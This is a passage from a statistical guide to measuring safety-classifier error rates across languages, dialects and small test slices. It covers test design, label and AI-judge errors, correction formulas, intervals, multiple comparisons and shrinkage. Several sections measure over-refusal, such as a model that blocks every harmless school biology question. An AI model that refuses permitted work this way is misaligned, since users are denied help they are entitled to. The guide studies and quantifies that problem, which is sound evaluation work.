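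A smaller risk is that published results can expose individual users. A slice such as "verified virologists who write in Icelandic" may contain two people, and reporting that the classifier flagged half of them would reveal something about each. Merging very small slices protects their members, and the slices' separate error rates would be too uncertain to use anyway. A developer can still test the classifier on such a slice with prompts written for the purpose, which reveal nothing about real users.

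## Test items and labels for each slice

A gap between two slices can come from the test instead of the classifier. In HASOC, a competition in detecting hate speech, the best system had an F1 score of 0.85 in Bodo, a language of north-east India with very little digital text, and 0.81 in English. Mustafa and Wu (2026) report in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that the analysis of the competition attributes the higher Bodo score partly to how the data sets were made. The Bodo annotators agreed with each other more often, and the Bodo items were easier on average. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the system understands Bodo better than English. Vajjala likewise argues that flawed test data account for some of the apparent shortcomings of safety classifiers.

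### Four sources of test prompts

| Source | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Translated English prompts | Same content in every language | Local kinds of harm, informal writing |
| Prompts written by native speakers | Realistic requests | An exact counterpart in other languages |
| Rule-based dialect conversion | Changes the grammar and little else | Vocabulary, spelling, topics |
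| Sampled real traffic | The mix of requests that users send | Reliable labels, rare harms, users who gave up |

Translating test prompts is cheap and allows a direct comparison between languages, but a label that is correct for the original may be wrong in another country. *PolyGuard* (2025), which introduced the multilingual benchmark that Astroware used for HaloGuard, builds it largely from translated prompts and copies their safety labels from the English originals. In the joint government exercise, one prompt meant to test copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, which applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The poem's copyright expired there in 2016, so helping with the request was not a violation.

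Translation can also remove the harm from a prompt. Suppose that 10% of harmful prompts become harmless in translation and the classifier correctly lets all of those through. If its true FNR is 5%, the test reports

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 14.5\%$$

Translation error rates can be much higher than 10%, although not every error changes the intent. Mustafa and Wu report that one benchmark, LinguaSafe, reduced its translation error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay by having a language model rewrite the translations and people correct them.

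Even a perfect translation of an English test covers only the harms in the original. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, adds seven local categories, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the state philosophy. Whether a safety classifier should block such requests is debatable, since some are political speech, but a translated test omits them. IndoSafety also found that models that looked safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese.

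Native speakers can write prompts that a translator would never produce. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote the 3,000 items of BengaliMoralBench, which cover situations such as etiquette during power cuts. Collecting native prompts is expensive and doesn't guarantee a representative test. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. Native prompts also make languages harder to compare, because a higher error rate in Bengali may only mean that the Bengali prompts were harder. An evaluator could measure the gap between languages with translated prompts, then use native prompts to look for failures that the translations miss.

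For dialects, a program can rewrite standard prompts using the grammatical rules of a variety such as African American English. The content and label stay the same, so the test isolates the effect of grammar. However, much of the bias in the earlier study of tweets came from words that annotators misunderstood, and a program that changes only grammar would not add those words. The program may also apply its rules more consistently than any real speaker. A small gap in error rates between the original and converted prompts is therefore weak evidence that the classifier treats speakers of the dialect equally.

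Real traffic has the right vocabulary, spelling and mix of topics, but no labels. *PolyGuard* used two models to label its English prompts and a third to settle disagreements. For real multilingual conversations, it used GPT-4o alone because the other main labelling model, Llama Guard 3, performed poorly on them. The labels on the most realistic part of the data were therefore checked the least.

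### What existing benchmarks cover

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of which test safety. They scored each on nine dimensions, from 0 (absent) to 2 (systematic):

| Dimension | What earns a 2 | Average, safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Native data | Mostly native-language material | 1.07 |
| Dialect and code-switching | A core condition that the test varies | 0.44 |
| Scarce data | A method for dealing with scarcity | 1.33 |
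| Cultural adaptation | Local design from the start | 0.96 |
| Local harm categories | Categories derived locally | 0.81 |
| Community validation | Participation throughout | 0.78 |
| Disaggregated results | Full results by language, with analysis | 1.44 |
| Over-refusal | A measured rate on harmless inputs | 0.93 |
| Operational use | Use in a live system | 0.78 |

Dialect and code-switching score lowest, with 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks scoring zero. This lack of coverage can hide very large errors. CSRT, one of the few benchmarks that mix languages, tested filters that block text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The filters blocked 97.9% of harmless code-switched queries and 87.1% of harmless Bengali ones.

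Seven safety benchmarks got full marks for native data, but none of them did for measuring over-refusal, a gap that the averages don't show. Anyone who wants to measure a classifier's FPR on harmless requests written by native speakers will therefore probably have to build the test. These counts are approximate because scoring was partly subjective. When the second author rescored 12 benchmarks, the two authors gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time, and agreement was particularly low on native data and dialect.

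### Matched pairs

The difficulty of the harmless prompts strongly affects the measured FPR, so an evaluator needs to keep it similar between slices. One way is to write matched pairs of harmless and harmful prompts that share a topic and vocabulary and differ only in intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes how Astroware did this for its training data, creating a harmless counterpart to every harmful subcategory from one of nine angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensics. For arson, both sides use words like "accelerant" and "pour pattern". In a harmless prompt, a user might ask how investigators recognise a pour pattern, and in its harmful twin, how to avoid leaving one.

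The same construction works for testing. A classifier that reacts only to alarming words will flag both halves of a pair or neither, so its FPR and FNR add up to 100%, as they do for random guessing. If an evaluator translates both halves into Hindi and the sum rises, a change in topics can't explain the rise, but a bad translation could.

Both halves of a matched pair must stay out of the training data. Astroware assigns a prompt, its mirror and all their translations to the same part of its data, because a model trained on one half might recognise the topic in the other. Matched pairs consist entirely of borderline cases, so the FPR on them will usually be much higher than on ordinary traffic.

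### Human labels

People from different countries disagree about how serious a harm is. If Kenyan annotators label the Swahili prompts and French annotators label the French ones, a difference in the annotators' strictness will look like a difference in the classifier's performance. An evaluator can check for this by asking both groups to label a shared set of translated prompts. The results may still differ for good reasons, as the copyright example shows, so a report should state whose law and whose policy the labels follow.

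Vij and colleagues found that when human annotators judged the English and non-English responses to the same prompt differently, the responses differed in content in over 80% of cases. The remaining mismatches had other causes, including the annotators' subjectivity. Some annotators also changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

Wrong labels can affect one error rate far more than the other. Astroware reviewed 1,420 of its classifier's apparent errors on English benchmarks and concluded that 77% of the missed harms were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful, such as "Tell me a joke about men", while only 3% of the false positives were mislabelled. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's measured FNR from 9.5% to 3.1%.

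Some of these labels look wrong, but the corrected rate is probably too favourable. Astroware judged the labels by its own policy and reviewed only cases where the classifier and the benchmark disagreed. If the benchmark mislabelled a harmful prompt as harmless and the classifier let it through, nobody checked the label. This kind of review can remove apparent misses but can't find new ones. A fairer check would also relabel a random sample of the cases where the two agreed.

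### AI judges

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators often ask another language model to judge the prompts or responses. These judges are less accurate in some languages than in others. Vij and colleagues compared an AI judge with human annotators on responses in ten languages:

| Language | Judge and humans disagree |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
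| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

The largest disagreements are roughly as large as the gaps in safety between languages that the exercise set out to measure. Vij and colleagues avoided this problem by using the human labels for their main results. The amount of training data in a language doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Japanese has far more than Swahili. Disagreement may look low in Cantonese partly because its test left out jailbreaks, which caused the most disagreement in every other non-English language.

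The judge's most common mistake was to accept a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human annotator thought the level of detail encouraged the user.

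Other studies find that judges do worse in some languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews work in which judges agree less with humans in Bengali and Odia, especially when the judge scores a single answer rather than comparing two. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used GPT-4o to judge all 60,000 responses in their Indic study. In an audit of 3,000 responses, its agreement with humans was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the inconsistency they found between languages may therefore come from the judge.

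Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* shows that a judge can reverse the direction of a gap. The test used 30 questions that asylum seekers or asylum officers might ask a chatbot, in English and in Farsi. Three models answered them, and three safety classifiers that accept a written policy then assessed the answers. Each classifier received the policy once in English and once in Farsi. A bilingual researcher scored the same answers. These are the average scores from the researcher and from one of the classifiers, FlowJudge, where 5 is fully safe:

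| Answers | Human | FlowJudge, English policy | FlowJudge, Farsi policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, English | 4.53 | 4.83 | 4.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Farsi | 4.31 | 4.72 | 4.68 |
| GPT-4o, English | 3.93 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o, Farsi | 3.66 | 4.56 | 4.63 |
| Mistral Small, English | 4.10 | 4.20 | 4.86 |
| Mistral Small, Farsi | 3.55 | 4.65 | 4.82 |

The researcher rated the Farsi answers lower for all three models. With the English policy, FlowJudge rated them higher for two of the three.

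Switching the language of the policy also changed the results, although both versions had the same meaning. Scores from Glider, another of the classifiers, changed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36–53% of answers, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or fail, changed its verdict on 10–21%. FlowJudge's scores changed by two or more points for at most 3.3% of answers, but Mozilla.ai points out that this may reflect leniency, since a judge that scores almost everything high has little room to vary. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test used 30 questions per language and one human annotator, but Glider's instability is too large to dismiss.

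*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns that when an automated judge's thresholds have been checked only in English, its decisions are markedly less reliable in lower-resource languages, and users see no sign of this.

### Harm that nobody reviews

Developers often review only the requests their classifier flags. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, reviewers would read the 278 flagged requests and find 180 harmful and 98 harmless. They would never see the 20 harmful requests among the 9,722 that got through. If 500 harmful requests had got through, the reviewers would find the same counts, but the FNR would be 74% instead of 10%.

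The FPR hardly depends on the unreviewed traffic. It would be 1.00% in one case and 1.05% in the other, because nearly all unflagged requests are harmless either way. A developer that reviews only flagged requests can therefore estimate over-blocking reasonably well, but it can't calculate an FNR.

To estimate how many harmful requests the classifier missed, the developer can also review a random sample of unflagged requests. If reviewers find $x$ harmful requests in a sample of $m$, and $N$ requests went unflagged, the estimate is $N x / m$. This review is slow when harmful requests are rare. With 20 harmful requests among 9,722, a reviewer reads about 490 requests on average to find one. If only one unflagged request in 100,000 is harmful, finding one takes more than 1,600 hours at a minute per request, and the developer has to repeat this for every slice. Staff also have to read the conversations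 of people the classifier never flagged.

A developer can reduce the number of requests to review by sampling more heavily from those that scored just below the threshold. For example, reviewers might read all of those and one in 1,000 of the others, then count each harmful request they find among the others as 1,000. This works well if most missed harmful requests score near the threshold. In a language the classifier can't read, harmful requests may get very low scores, so the method helps least there, even though those slices have the greatest need for it. Choosing the sample with a different classifier, preferably one trained on that language, would help.

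If an AI judge reads all the unflagged traffic, its mistakes can easily outnumber the real harms. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones. Among the 9,722 unflagged requests, it would label 18 of the 20 real harms and 97 harmless requests as harmful. Counting all 115 as missed harms would give an FNR of 39% instead of 10%.

A judge can also err in the other direction, by missing failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the known types of failure, and it reported no failures in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a near-zero failure rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of how many failures there are.

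### Correcting for a judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how accurate a judge is can correct the judge's total without knowing which verdicts were wrong. For this correction, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening.

Take a test made up only of harmless prompts, where the judge reads each response and decides whether it is a refusal. Let $\theta$ be the true share of refusals, which here is the safeguard's FPR. Let $q_1$ be the share of real refusals that the judge recognises (its sensitivity), and $q_0$ the share of real answers that it recognises as answers (its specificity). The judge then reports a refusal rate of

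$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts real refusals, and the second counts answers that the judge mistook for refusals. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose that a safeguard refuses 5% of harmless prompts in both English and Farsi, but the judge is worse in Farsi. This is plausible, because Vij and colleagues found that models often avoid direct refusals in Farsi, which would be impolite, so a refusal and a cautious answer can look alike. With invented accuracies:

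| | English | Farsi |
|---|---|---|
| True FPR | 5% | 5% |
| Refusals recognised ($q_1$) | 95% | 85% |
| Answers recognised ($q_0$) | 99% | 90% |
| FPR according to the judge ($p$) | 5.7% | 13.75% |
| FPR after correction | 5% | 5% |

For Farsi, the correction is

$$\frac{0.1375 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.85 - 1} = \frac{0.0375}{0.75} = 5\%$$

Without it, the safeguard would seem to refuse Farsi speakers more than twice as often. Most of the false gap comes from answers the judge mislabeled as refusals. Lee and colleagues show that a judge overestimates any rate below $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$, which is 40% for the Farsi judge. Since most safeguards have an FPR well below that, a poor judge will usually overstate over-blocking.

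The correction needs the judge's accuracy in each language. Applying the English values to Farsi would give 13.6%, leaving almost all of the false gap. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the danger with two models answering biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate in the judge's raw verdicts, and 33 points less accurate after a correction that assumed the judge was equally accurate on both models. Fiedler compared models rather than slices, but the algebra is the same.

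Small mistakes in the accuracy estimates also matter. If the evaluator in the Farsi example estimated $q_0$ at 86% instead of 90%, the corrected FPR would be slightly below zero. The problem gets worse as the judge's accuracy gets closer to that of guessing, because the denominator $q_0+q_1-1$ approaches zero.

The joint exercise's disagreement rates are not enough for this correction because they combine both kinds of mistake into one number. To estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ separately, people have to label responses in each language, including enough real refusals and real answers. The labeled responses should resemble those in the main test, because a judge that does well on direct requests may do badly on jailbreaks.

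Prediction-powered inference is a more recent method that also combines many AI verdicts with a few human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with the Rogan–Gladen formula and finds it more precise. People label a random sample from the slice, the judge labels both that sample and the full set, and the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

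Here $\bar Y$ is the rate according to people, and the bracket is the difference between the judge's rates on the full set and on the sample. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is. Suppose people find refusals in 5.4% of 500 Farsi responses, while the judge reports 14.2% for the same 500 and 13.75% for the full set. For the judge in the example, the best weight is about 0.3, so the estimate is

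$$5.4\% + 0.3 \times (13.75\% - 14.2\%) \approx 5.3\%$$

If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. This makes the method more stable than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge is poor, although in Fiedler's biology test the method still overstated the true difference about threefold. Lee and colleagues object that it can be biased if the labelled sample has a different mix of responses from the full set. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the share of refusals differs between the two, provided the judge's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on answers each stay the same. A developer that can draw a random sample from each slice should probably use prediction-powered inference, while one that has to reuse older labels from the same language may do better with Rogan–Gladen.

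## Estimating error rates when a slice is small

Even with perfect labels, an error rate measured on a handful of test items can be far from the true one. The pseudonymous test of Claude Fable 5, which had 15 questions in each of eight subjects, is useful for learning the statistics because readers can check its conclusions against the raw counts it includes.

### What 15 questions can show

An exact 95% interval covers all the true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. In the *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, Fable 5 blocked 15 of 15 biology questions. The lower end of the interval is the true block rate $p$ at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

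$$p^{15} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.78$$

The same reasoning gives the other intervals:

| Subject | Blocked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 100% | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 73% | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 60% | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 53% | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0–22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0–8% |

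So 15 questions are enough to show that Fable 5 blocked most school biology at the time, but they barely narrow down the rate for virology. The intervals are also calculated as if the questions were a random sample of their subject, but the first 15 questions in a benchmark are not a random sample.

The formula in most introductory textbooks, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, shouldn't be used here, because for 15 of 15 it gives 100% plus or minus zero. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson intervals for each group of patients. These avoid the problem and are usually a little narrower than exact intervals. For biology, with 15 of 15, the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 100%.

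Fable 5 blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, so the study describes these fields as clean. But that result is compatible with a true block rate of nearly 8%, which would be a lot of over-blocking for a general-purpose product.

There is a shortcut for results with no errors, called the rule of three. If a classifier makes no errors on $n$ items, the true error rate is probably below $3/n$:

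$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 45 questions, this gives an upper limit of 6.7%. The interval in the table has a higher limit, 8%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of a result this good if the true error rate is at the limit, while the rule allows 5%.

The rule is especially useful for missed harm, where developers tend to report that no attack succeeded. If testers try 30 harmful requests in Thai and the classifier catches all of them, its FNR in Thai could still be 10%. Showing that the FNR is below 1% takes about 300 harmful requests with no misses, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

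### Comparing two slices

The study's first key finding is that Fable 5 blocks high-school biology more often than virology. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap this large if the two subjects really had the same block rate. Across both subjects, Fable 5 blocked 26 questions and answered four, and all four were about virology. If the subject made no difference, the chance of that would be

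$$\frac{\binom{15}{4}}{\binom{30}{4}} = \frac{1{,}365}{27{,}405} \approx 0.05$$

The opposite result, with all four answers in biology, would be just as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.10. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the study hasn't established that Fable 5 blocks biology more than virology.

A one-sided test would give a p-value just under 0.05, but it is appropriate only if the tester predicted the direction beforehand. Here the natural prediction was the opposite, because virology is closer to what the classifier is supposed to block.

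Fable 5 blocked 15 of 15 biology questions and 0 of 15 mathematics questions. This difference is almost certainly not due to chance, with a p-value of about one in 78 million.

A p-value of 0.10 doesn't show that biology and virology have the same rate either. Even if the true rates were 100% and 73%, a test with 15 questions per subject would reach significance only about 37% of the time. This probability, called the test's power, would be about 85% with 30 questions per subject.

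To plan a test, an evaluator can turn this around and calculate how many items each slice needs. For two true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the approximate number is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Some examples:

| True rates | Items needed per slice |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 60 |
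| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

A small test is enough to detect a large gap, such as a subject where the classifier blocks almost everything. But a well-tuned classifier has an FPR of around 1% or less, and at that level it takes thousands of harmless prompts in each language to find out whether Hindi speakers face twice the rate of English speakers.

Many tests will be too small to detect a gap between groups reliably, and their reports shouldn't present a non-significant gap as evidence of fairness. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) sensibly treats a comparison as inconclusive if its power to detect a gap of a chosen size is below 80%.

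### Items that are not independent

All these calculations assume that each item provides separate evidence. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) re-analyses a test where this assumption is false. The test measured five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. A system that transcribes one snippet from a speaker badly will probably transcribe that speaker's other snippets badly too.

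Treating the snippets as independent made race and gender appear to interact, so that the error rate for some groups was more than the sum of the two separate effects. Averaging the snippets for each speaker left the separate effects in place but removed the evidence for an interaction.

A common approximation for the effective number of items is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of items per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. There are about 41 snippets per speaker, so with an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 4,282 snippets would be worth about 480 independent ones.

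The prompts in a safety classifier test are often related to one another. Many may come from one template, one user's traffic or a single answer by a language model. A thousand variations on a complaint about a late delivery are much weaker evidence of a classifier's error rate than a thousand unrelated requests.

### The worst of many slices

Testing many small slices can also produce large gaps by chance. Suppose a classifier has an FPR of exactly 5% in each of 20 slices, and an evaluator tests it on 100 harmless items per slice. The worst slice will typically have a measured FPR of about 9% and the best about 1%, a gap of eight percentage points even though the true rates are identical. There is a 44% chance that at least one slice will have a measured rate of 10% or more, twice the true rate.

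The worst slice's FNR is still the right quantity to estimate for the headline figure on missed harm, but the highest measured FNR tends to overstate it.

The usual protection against false alarms is to demand stronger evidence when making more comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. The eight subjects in the Fable 5 study form 28 pairs, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018:

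| Comparison | p-value | Below 0.0018? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and mathematics | 0.00000001 | Yes |
| Virology and mathematics | 0.00005 | Yes |
| Chemistry and mathematics | 0.0007 | Yes |
| Medicine and mathematics | 0.0022 | No |
| Biology and medicine | 0.006 | No |
| Biology and chemistry | 0.017 | No |
| Biology and virology | 0.10 | No |

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but relaxes the threshold after each significant result. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first that misses its threshold. By this method, the gap between medicine and mathematics is also significant. The study therefore supports concluding that Fable 5 blocked biology, virology, chemistry and medicine more than mathematics, but it doesn't support ranking those four.

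For an exploratory search, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is often better. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it reports, instead of the chance of any false alarm. It would add biology's gaps with medicine and chemistry to the list, but not biology's gap with virology.

A stricter significance threshold requires a larger test set. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons, distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% one takes about 4,400 items per slice instead of 2,300.

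### Correcting the size of a gap

These corrections help decide whether a gap exists, but they don't correct its size. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found that six common summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates, all overstated the true differences on average. In their simulations, dividing the same 5,000 people into more groups increased the overstatement. A report covering 40 languages could therefore look less fair than one covering 15 age groups even if the true differences were the same.

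They propose measuring the variance between groups, because its bias has a simple formula. The observed variance is, on average, the true variance plus the average sampling variance. For $K$ slices with measured rates $\hat p_k$ and mean $\bar p$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k(\hat p_k-\bar p)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n_k}$$

or zero if this is negative. Suppose that the 20 slices had a mean FPR of 5% and a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. With 100 items per slice, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Subtracting the variances, not the standard deviations, leaves a true standard deviation of about 2.2 points.

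The bootstrap, a standard way to put an interval around this estimate, repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and recalculates the result. Each draw adds random variation, so a double correction is needed to subtract this variation as well as that in the original sample. In simulations with 100 groups, Lum and colleagues checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance. Uncorrected intervals contained it at most 15% of the time. Intervals with the simple correction contained it between 0% and 68% of the time, depending on the scenario, and intervals with the double correction contained it between 93% and 99.7% of the time.

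The correction can change the conclusion. On US census data, a model that predicted high incomes seemed to have clearly different detection rates by race and by age. After the double correction, Lum and colleagues could no longer rule out equal rates.

Readers understand a maximum gap more easily than a variance, and an evaluator who reports the maximum gap can use simulation to show how large a gap chance alone would produce. The evaluator simulates many tests in which every slice has the pooled error rate and its actual number of items, then records the largest gap in each test. In the example with 20 slices, a gap of eight points would be ordinary. To estimate the worst slice's error rate, it is better to identify the slice on one half of the data and measure its rate on the other half, which was not used to choose it.

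### Five requests behind a cell

Many cells in published benchmarks are based on very little data. Kang and colleagues report error rates to three decimal places for each category of legal rule in POLY-GUARD. They had a language model write five harmless and five harmful requests per rule. The State Bar of Texas contributed eight rules in six categories, so its whole table of false positive rates is based on 40 harmless requests. The printed averages imply that four of the categories have five harmless requests each and two have ten.

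In one of these categories, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail has an FPR of 0.600, which is three requests out of five, with a 95% interval from 15% to 95%. Most of the other classifiers have an FPR of 0.000 there, but none out of five is compatible with a true rate of up to 52%.

Averaging over all six categories helps, but the sample is still small. Bedrock blocked 6 of the 40 harmless Texas requests, or 15%, its highest rate for any of the seven legal bodies in the benchmark. Across all seven, the published rates work out to 81 of 1,000 requests, or 8.1%. If that were also the true rate for Texas, Bedrock would block six or more of the 40 about 10% of the time. With seven legal bodies, the highest rate could easily be this far above the overall rate by chance.

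Bedrock's lowest rate was 3.6%, on 225 requests based on District of Columbia Bar rules. If the requests are treated as independent, the difference between this rate and the rate for the other six bodies combined has a p-value of about 0.005, or 0.03 after a Bonferroni correction for seven comparisons. But the requests come in groups of five for the same rule, and a correlation of 0.2 within each group would raise the corrected p-value to about 0.24.

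None of this undermines the benchmark's overall results. The miss rates for law as a whole are based on 1,000 harmful requests, and the section on the EU AI Act has about 100 queries in each category. But a reader who looks up the error rate for a single legal category needs to know how many requests it is based on, and the tables of error rates don't include that number.

### Borrowing strength

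An evaluator can often improve the estimate for a small slice by using data from other slices. If a classifier wrongly blocks about 5% of harmless requests in most languages, and 3 of 20 (15%) in a newly tested one, the true rate in that language is probably below 15%. Statisticians call this method borrowing strength. They also call it shrinkage, because it moves extreme estimates towards the average.

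The simplest version is the beta-binomial model. It treats what the evaluator knows from other slices as $m$ imaginary items with an error rate of $p_0$, and adds them to the $x$ errors observed in $n$ real items:

$$\hat p = \frac{m\,p_0 + x}{m+n}$$

With $p_0 = 5\%$ and $m = 100$, 3 errors in 20 become

$$\frac{100\times 0.05+3}{100+20} = \frac{8}{120} \approx 6.7\%$$

The more real data a slice has, the less the estimate moves:

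| Errors | Raw rate | After borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 6.7% |
| 30 of 200 | 15% | 11.7% |
| 300 of 2,000 | 15% | 14.5% |

The weight $m$ should reflect how much the slices really differ. If $V$ is the true variance between them, then

$$m = \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{V} - 1$$

The 20 slices have a corrected standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, which gives a weight of about 100. If the slices differed more, $V$ would be larger and each slice's estimate would depend less on the other slices.

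The model also gives a narrower interval. For 3 errors in 20, the exact interval is 3% to 38%, while the model's is about 3% to 12%. Nearly all of that extra precision comes from assuming that the new language resembles the others.

### Tests of borrowing methods

*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) borrows strength by modelling a classifier's scores instead of its verdicts, because scores contain more information. Suppose a classifier blocks none of 20 harmless requests, but several of them score just below the threshold. The raw FPR is 0%, yet the scores suggest that the classifier would block some similar requests. The method fits a statistical model to all the scores, using each person's group, true class and other characteristics, and then calculates what share of each group would be above the threshold.

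They tested this on a simulated heart-risk screening task, with five million artificial people whose characteristics matched US health data. They drew samples of up to 10,000 people and compared the estimates with the true rates. In all six versions of the task, at least one of their models was more accurate than the raw rates, and the gains were largest in the smallest groups. They found a similar pattern in real hospital records of people with diabetes, using samples of 5,000 patients from a data set of 96,229 admissions.

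When characteristics such as race and age interacted, a model that only added up their separate effects could be less accurate than the raw rates. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend checking how well the model predicts held-out scores, and using the raw rates for any group where it predicts poorly. Their intervals were also slightly too narrow.

Outside evaluators usually can't use this method on a commercial safeguard, because they see only whether it blocked a request. The structured regression method that Herlihy and colleagues developed needs only the error rate and size of each slice. It predicts a slice's rate from its attributes, so the estimate for medical questions in Hindi can draw on other Hindi questions and other medical questions. If $\phi_k$ lists the attributes of slice $k$, the method chooses the coefficients $\theta$ that minimise

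$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{\sigma^2}\bigl(\hat p_k-\theta_0-\theta\cdot\phi_k\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

The first term rewards a close fit, especially for large slices, and the second penalises large effects. The attributes include an indicator for each exact combination, so with $\lambda = 0$ the method reproduces the raw rates. With a very large $\lambda$, every slice gets the same rate. The method chooses a value in between by testing its predictions on held-out data.

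Herlihy and colleagues used the same diabetes records as the earlier study but a different prediction task. They drew evaluation sets of 5,000 patients and divided them into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and the group of Hispanic women aged 80 or over had six. Structured regression and two simpler forms of shrinkage were much more accurate than the raw rates, particularly for groups of 25 or fewer. All three methods also outperformed the score-based method of Miller and colleagues, whose intervals missed the true values too often.

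The simpler methods did about as well as structured regression, so an evaluator who only wants better estimates may not need anything more complicated than the beta-binomial model. Structured regression has the advantage of a tested way to calculate intervals. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true rate about as often as they should. This modest gain is equivalent to at most about 56% more data, so the estimate for a group of six patients remains very uncertain.

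The regression can also help explain a gap. If adding an indicator for "Hindi and medicine" doesn't improve the fit, the separate effects of language and subject may be enough to explain the high error rate. Using this kind of test on the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found differences between groups in the FPR but not in the FNR. They sensibly conclude that they had too little data on the FNR, not that it was equal across groups.

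*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to organisations that use the same model. Each organisation shares only the number of items and the average error for each group. In a test with census data from 50 US states and territories, using the other places' figures typically halved the error of the raw rates when data were scarce, and it helped in all but two places. The method improved the estimates even when only one other organisation took part. Companies that use the same safety classifier could pool their results this way without sharing any conversations.

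Borrowing information from other slices works badly when a slice has almost no data. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) compares two methods on simulated school assessments. The newer method's errors were nearly four times as large in groups with three or fewer pupils as in groups with more than 30, while the established method's were about 1.7 times as large. Both methods did worse when the groups truly differed from one another.

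### When borrowing hides a bad slice

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can be badly wrong about an unusual slice. Suppose that someone had tested Fable 5 on many subjects, found an average FPR of 5%, and used the same weight of 100 for school biology. The estimate for 15 blocks out of 15 would be

$$\frac{5+15}{100+15} \approx 17\%$$

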